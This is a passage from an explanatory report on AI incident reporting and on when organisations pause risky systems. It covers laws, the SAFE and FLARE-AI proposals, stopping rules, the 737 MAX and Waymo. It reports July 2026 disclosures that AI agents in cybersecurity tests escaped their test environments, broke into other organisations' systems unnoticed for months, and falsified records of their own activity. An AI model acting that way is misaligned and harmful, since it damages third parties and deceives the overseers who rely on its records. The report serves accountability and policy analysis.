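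If a regulator required a full report on every error, it would have little time to read the important ones, because one district may cancel hundreds of alerts a year. Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute over wider reporting, which burdens both companies and authorities but can also expose harms that look trivial one at a time and are severe in total. A sensible compromise would be to require regular totals of flags and cancellations, and an individual report whenever someone acts on a flag that a reviewer has cancelled. Such cases should be rare, and each would show that a safeguard had failed.

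### Older rules for cars and medical devices

Some sectors had reporting duties before the AI laws. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The rule covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report when a car brakes just in time to avoid a pedestrian.

Of this group of laws, the US rules for medical devices come closest to compulsory near-miss reporting. They apply to AI software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a device. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt.

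Malfunction reporting is poorly suited to devices with known error rates. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended. Suppose a manufacturer states that its program detects 90% of tumours, and the program misses one that a radiologist then finds. The manufacturer can argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the miss may be one of the expected 10%. Only a run of misses would show that the program was performing worse than stated, and a hospital would have to count them to notice.

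### The July 2026 disclosures

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. These events are the most prominent test so far of whether developers report AI incidents, and to whom, although they did not involve flagging people.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place, and Anthropic does not notice |
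| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records, halts its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
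| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before learning who was behind it. OpenAI (2026) says that its own security team also found the unusual activity, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies made contact.

Three incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had gone unnoticed for up to three months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

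Reporting an incident can lead other organisations to find similar ones. One company's account prompted another to look for the same problem, and the second company found three cases within two days. Others followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident from its own testing on 4 August.

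But the disclosures were voluntary, so the companies largely decided what to reveal. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, study only 18 days of activity. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to an incident the company had not disclosed, which involved a German website in May.

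### What regulators did next

California's new law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

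That last point is debatable. The exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, and the outside investigators found that agents had falsified some records of their own activity. However, the deception would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a vague standard for a company to apply to itself.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold by saying that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but the law is meant to give the state early evidence of dangerous behaviour, and it did not require a report when a developer's models broke into another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. In August, OpenAI asked California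 to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into the OpenAI case. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

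The EU case may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts uphold that reading, the duty to report would depend on where the harm occurs, which a developer may not know when its reporting deadline starts running.

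A deadline that runs from discovery, such as SB 53's 15 days, also does not cover incidents that nobody has noticed. A developer that never searches its records can therefore leave incidents unreported without missing the deadline. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after it had identified all the incidents, but the earliest dated from April.

### Who keeps the public record?

The AI Incident Database, which logged the Kenwood case, has a much broader definition of an incident than any of these laws. It covers alleged cases where an AI system played a part in harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that looks for incidents and hazards in reputable news media. Its entry on Anthropic's incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach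 Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary labelled as AI-generated and a warning not to treat the information as the OECD's official view.

The companies that know most about their AI systems' failures share little of what they know. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would collect and share their own incident data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that they mostly have not, and attributes much of this to liability. A frank internal account of how a product hurt someone would be useful evidence in a lawsuit against the company. He therefore advises companies to have their lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements.

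He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, such as attacks on models, because there are established ways of sharing security data and companies object less. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the relevant terms and create a path to federal incident reporting. Starting with security is politically realistic, but it would delay reporting of wrongful arrests and stopped benefits, which affect the people with the least power to make themselves heard.

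FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is meant to make reporting easier for outsiders. Someone who finds a flaw in one chatbot may suspect that a dozen others share it, but each company has its own form and categories. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI's single form, which has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. The program then prepares one report for every developer, security body and database that the flaw concerns. It accepts incidents as well as flaws, so the person reporting does not have to tell them apart.

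At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It also covers only general-purpose AI, so a researcher could use it to report a way around a chatbot's safeguards, but a parent could not use it to report that their child was searched because of a gun detector.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as a confidential way to learn from security incidents and near misses, inspired by NASA's reporting system for pilots.

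According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report cases in which an AI system enters another organisation's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it should not. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the agent's records. A mistaken belief that the target was part of a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting. The timetable has four steps:

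1. The member notifies affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. It publishes a preliminary factual account within 30 days, when appropriate.
4. It provides an update on its remedies within 90 days.

If the deadlines run from discovery, Anthropic's public account would have met the first three, since it appeared four business days after the company had found all three incidents. The plan would therefore have done little to speed up that disclosure. It would mainly help by holding slower companies to the same pace and comparing incidents across companies, so that members could fix a weakness before it affected them.

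In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once filed a report with NASA, argues that the plan for SAFE lacks an independent public body like NASA to receive the reports. SAFE would consist of participating organisations, with governments as "non-controlling observers". He proposes that reports stay confidential but the lessons from them become public by default, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

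The draft calls for independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. That would stop Nvidia, for example, from suppressing a report about its own products. Independence would not help much if most members shared an interest in keeping a type of failure quiet. Accascina's rule on publication would address that problem more directly than changing who sits on the board.

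SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to companies that report. A reader commenting on Accascina's article pointed out that pilots file reports partly because doing so can spare them a penalty, and doubted that legislators would offer AI companies the same protection. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from potential members, but a company risks much less by agreeing with a draft than by handing over evidence of its own failure.

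Aviation's waiver for pilots does not cover accidents or crimes. A waiver for AI companies with the same limits would protect a company that reported a near miss, but not one whose agents had broken into someone else's systems. This seems fair, because it would encourage the reports that are hardest to obtain any other way without depriving victims of a remedy. A private alliance cannot grant such a waiver, so it would need a law.

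SAFE was still a draft open for public comment in August 2026. If it goes ahead, it will cover security failures by AI agents but not false flags. A similar exchange for school gun detectors could collect cases in which someone acted on a cancelled alert, and warn every district that uses the same settings.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

People often use incident databases to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of entries cannot answer that. Like the number of reports to NASA, it depends on how many events people report, and it also depends on how much people use AI:

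entries = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the database

Public databases rarely include the number of times a system was used, called its *exposure*. In the invented example below, a system's incident rate per use halves, yet its database entries triple.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 100 | 50 |
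| Incidents | 100 | 150 |
| Share that the press covers | 10% | 20% |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 30 |

The error can also go the other way. If journalists lose interest in false gun alerts because they have become common, entries will fall while the number of people stopped by police rises.

Relying on press reports distorts the mix of incidents recorded as well as the total. Journalists are likely to cover armed police surrounding a boy with a bag of crisps, especially if there is video. They are unlikely to cover a family that loses a month's benefit, and the family may not know that software was involved. The number of entries for each kind of harm therefore partly reflects what journalists find interesting. Companies' own monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported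 38.3% of the incidents.

There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. Anthropic described three incidents, which occurred in six test runs and affected three organisations, and the OECD monitor covers them in a single entry. The child benefit case could be one incident or about 14,400, one for each eligible family that lost payments. Either choice is reasonable, but if two databases choose differently, comparing their counts is meaningless.

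Anthropic's account is unusual in giving the number of test runs in which an incident could have happened, as well as the number of incidents. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access. The models were running without their usual safeguards on tasks that asked them to break into systems, so this rate is almost no use for estimating the risk from a customer's ordinary use. Four of the six runs also came from the same test scenario, so the six are not independent events.

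For systems that flag people, it is often easy to find out how much they are used. A school district's software can record how many alerts it raises, and a benefits agency knows how many claims it checks. A regulator could require operators to report these totals along with incidents, broken down by software version and type of use. It could then calculate wrongful stops per 1,000 alerts and compare districts, provided they looked equally hard for mistakes.

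Companies' reports under California's SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries starting 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If the first summary lists no incidents, that could mean that none occurred, that developers missed them or failed to report them, or that events like the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the law's definition.

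## How do organisations notice trouble early and decide to stop?

Incident reports prevent harm only if someone spots the pattern in them and then changes or stops the system. The FAA had thousands of records of close approaches near Washington but removed the dangerous stretch of helicopter route only after a collision there. Sociologists and engineers have studied why some organisations react to small warnings in time, mostly in work done by people rather than AI systems. An organisation can make stopping easier by deciding before launching a system how many errors are too many.

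### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

A *high-reliability organisation* runs hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than expected. The idea comes from researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grid management. Others applied it to nuclear power plants. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the features these researchers thought most important, including technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems.

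In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a colleague set out five principles. The table pairs each with a practice that an organisation using a flagging system could adopt.

| Principle | Meaning | A practice for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as signs of larger trouble | Investigate every call to the police about a cancelled alert, even if no officer sets out |
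| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust the first convenient explanation | Do not close a case as "human error" until someone has checked what the person saw on the screen |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know how the work is going today | Have a manager sit with the reviewers for one shift a month, sometimes in the evening |
| Commitment to resilience | Be ready to contain errors that get through | Practise recalling a police car after staff cancel an alert |
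| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank | Let any caseworker put a benefit suspension on hold without asking a manager |

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that the same sailor cannot order one. Aborting a carrier landing almost always leaves the aircraft safe. It is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

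A benefits agency can also err in a safe direction. If a caseworker wrongly decides not to suspend a payment, the agency overpays someone for a few weeks. A gun detector has no safe direction, because cancelling a real alert could get people killed. Front-line staff also need to know what the rest of the system is doing before they depart from a procedure. The principal at Kenwood used their own judgement without knowing that the reviewers had cancelled the alert.

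### Are some accidents inevitable?

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that combine two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part rapidly affects the others, which leaves little time to step in.

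On this view, a good safety culture cannot prevent every accident, and extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a Michigan reactor in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

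Scott Sagan, a political scientist, supported Perrow's view with a collection of near misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. The same cases can also support the opposing view, because no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident.

Leveson and her co-authors criticise both Perrow and his critics. Perrow classified whole industries by rough judgement. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, although both have good safety records. He rated manufacturing as much less prone, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. However, his critics' examples of aircraft carriers and air traffic control do not refute him, because these systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake.

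The high-reliability researchers also chose organisations with good safety records, so they cannot show that the practices they observed caused those records. They watched the carriers in peacetime, when commanders could postpone flights in bad weather with few consequences. Even then, carrier landings had a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities, according to Dulac and colleagues. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, whereas a company may update its AI system every few months.

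The most useful criticism for a deployer is that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, they produced false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated those signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed although every part had worked as specified. At Kenwood, likewise, the software sent the alert to everyone on its list and the reviewers cancelled it within two minutes.

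Designers can often choose how tightly to couple the parts of a system. In its 2025 rollout, HMRC suspended a family's payments as soon as a data match led it to open an enquiry. Giving families a month's notice loosened that coupling without relying on staff to become more alert.

Hospitals have tried high-reliability practices too, but there is little evidence on whether patients benefited. *Safety III*, which promotes a rival approach, cites research finding that healthcare has made fairly limited progress against preventable harm since 1999, apart from a few targeted areas. That finding does not compare hospitals that adopted the practices with those that did not. A fair comparison would have to measure harm from patient records, not incident reports. Withholding a risky treatment can also harm a patient, a conflict that aircraft carriers largely avoid in peacetime.

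### Setting the limit before launch

Organisations find it hard to stop a system they have paid for, announced and defended in public. Writing down a limit in advance can reduce a deployer's temptation to explain away bad results.

Suppose the safety case for a flagging system expects an average of two wrongful actions a month. Some months will be worse through bad luck alone. If errors happen independently and at a steady average rate *m*, the chance of exactly *k* errors in a month is:

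P(*k*) = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

This formula, the Poisson distribution, gives about a 0.5% chance of seven or more errors in a month when the average is two. A month that bad would occur by luck about once in 18 years, so seven errors are a good reason to pause and investigate.

A lower limit catches a real problem sooner but causes more needless pauses.

| Pause when a month's errors reach | Needless pauses, if the average is still 2 | Average wait for a pause, if the average has doubled to 4 |
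|---|---|---|
| 5 | One every 19 months | 2.7 months |
| 6 | One every 5 years | 4.7 months |
| 7 | One every 18 years | 9 months |
| 8 | One every 76 years | 20 months |

A limit of seven works well for a sudden large increase but poorly for a moderate one. If the error rate doubled, the system would run for another nine months on average and wrongly affect about 18 more people than expected.

A deployer can do better by carrying any excess over to the next month. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each month it adds the number of wrongful actions and subtracts three, halfway between the expected rate and the doubled one. If the score falls below zero, it resets to zero, and if it reaches five, the deployer pauses the system. Engineers call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

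| Month | Wrongful actions | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 (pause) |

No single month came close to seven, but the months together justify a pause. On average, this rule catches a doubled error rate in about five months, compared with nine for the limit of seven. It causes a needless pause about once in 16 years, only slightly more often than that limit does.

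The more organisations use the same rule, the more needless pauses there will be in total. If 24 school districts each adopted the limit of seven, one would pause without good reason about every nine months. The harm depends on what a pause involves. Switching off a gun detector might leave a real gun unnoticed, but a district could instead keep the cameras running and send alerts only to trained reviewers until it found the cause. A district also has to raise its estimate of expected errors as use grows, or it may pause after doubling its cameras just because it has more alerts.

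Under-reporting can make any of these rules fail. Suppose the deployer sets the limit of seven assuming that staff record every wrongful action, but they record only half. If the true average doubles from two to four, the recorded average will be two, as predicted in the safety case, and the monthly count will reach seven only about once in 18 years. The rule may even discourage reporting, because whoever records the seventh error stops everyone's work. The count should therefore come from records that those staff do not control, such as police call logs.

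Some events, such as police responding to a cancelled alert, should trigger a pause the first time they happen.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX used conventional flight software, not AI, but its regulator, the FAA, had an unusually explicit warning. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, and it decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

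On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if the 737 MAX kept flying with the directive but without the redesign, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 more fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing 2,921 people. The crash and death figures come from The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, by the committee's Democratic majority staff, gives them as more than 15 crashes and over 2,900 deaths. An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December, and the aircraft stayed in service.

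The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and the decision looks less reckless over that shorter period. If the forecast crashes are spread evenly over the fleet's life, the rate is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of another crash among the 387 aircraft in service by March would have been roughly 2% over the seven months to July.

However, the forecast assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. If ten pilots in 100 had failed instead of one, and the risk had risen in proportion, the chance of another crash by July would have been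 over 20%.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended changes to the forecasting method. A rule for when to stop that is based on such a forecast should use the pessimistic assumption as well as the expected one, especially when one input can change the result tenfold.

The forecast also may not have reached the people who could ground the aircraft. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not say which senior officials had known about it. In February 2019, Bahrami told the committee's leaders that the crash was a one-off. That month, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had broken no rules in its work on MCAS. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

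On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. This crash and the earlier one killed 346 people in total. By 12 March, authorities in countries including China, Britain, France and Australia had grounded the aircraft, while the FAA maintained that its data gave no basis for doing so. On 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage was in the position that allows MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon. *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (FAA, 2020) confirms the date.

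The FAA had some reason to hesitate after the second crash. A government audit quoted by AVweb found that the first flight data was too rough to compare with the Lion Air data, and that early information suggested MCAS might not be involved. According to HSToday, the auditors said the FAA had broadly followed its own process for assessing risk after an accident.

The FAA was waiting for evidence that the aircraft was dangerous, while other regulators would not let it fly without better evidence that it was safe. After two crashes in under five months and a forecast of more, the other regulators' approach was more sensible. According to the US Department of Transportation, the FAA has since directed Boeing to monitor its production using measurements that trigger corrective action when they pass set limits. Those limits concern factory quality, but a forecast of crashes could also have a limit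 that triggers action.

### Waymo's second pause

Waymo's driverless taxis began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, some failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The recall report described more than a dozen cases of vehicles entering closed work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides resumed in July.

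The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

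| | Boeing 737 MAX | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop it | The FAA in the United States; other regulators in their own airspace | The DMV in California; Waymo everywhere |
| Evidence before the stop | Two fatal crashes and a forecast of more | Repeated incursions into work zones; no reported injuries or collisions in the November one |
| Time from first warning | Four and a half months after the first crash | Waymo paused within days of incidents on 18 May; the DMV acted six days after the incursion in November |
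| What stopped | All flights | Driverless freeway trips; city trips continued |

The DMV acted on hazards and near misses without waiting for an injury. The restart in July was the weaker step. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters with closed lanes and no incursions to support a claim that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes they encounter. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo's cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure helps only if someone counts closed freeway lanes separately. The DMV now requires evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. A gradual restart would also limit the harm if a fix failed again, as HMRC limited harm by capping new child benefit cases.

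Waymo's other recalls show that a stop can be limited in scope. It recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and 3,791 in May 2026 because they could drive into floodwater. For the flooding problem, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

### Should a good average count against a pause?

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but it had also put more cars on the road.

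A good average can hide poor performance in one setting. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, 99 on ordinary roads and one in freeway work zones, and driverless cars would have 18 and five over the same distance. The driverless cars would have 77% fewer crashes overall but five times as many in the work zones, where people are repairing the freeway. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said before the company's freeway launch that freeway collisions are more severe because of the higher speeds (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

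Another reason not to compare a fleet with an average driver is that a single software fault can cause failures in thousands of cars, while a careless person drives only one. Three Waymo cars entered the same closed zone on the same day, probably because they ran the same software. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, argues in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard.

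A system's average performance should still influence how much of it to stop, because people will use something else in the meantime. If Waymo's figures are right, taking its cars off every road could cause more injuries than it prevented, since many passengers would switch to human drivers. California avoided most of that risk by leaving the cars on city streets. Grounding the MAX after the first crash would mainly have meant lost money and cancelled flights, because most passengers would have flown on other airliners, which were very safe.

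Anyone who earns money from a system has a reason to delay stopping it. Waymo paused voluntarily in May despite this, but the DMV has less reason to delay because it loses no fares when the cars stay off the freeway. A state agency could have the same power to stop school gun detectors. If it agreed a limit with each district before launch and could read the police call logs itself, it would not have to wait for the district to admit a problem.
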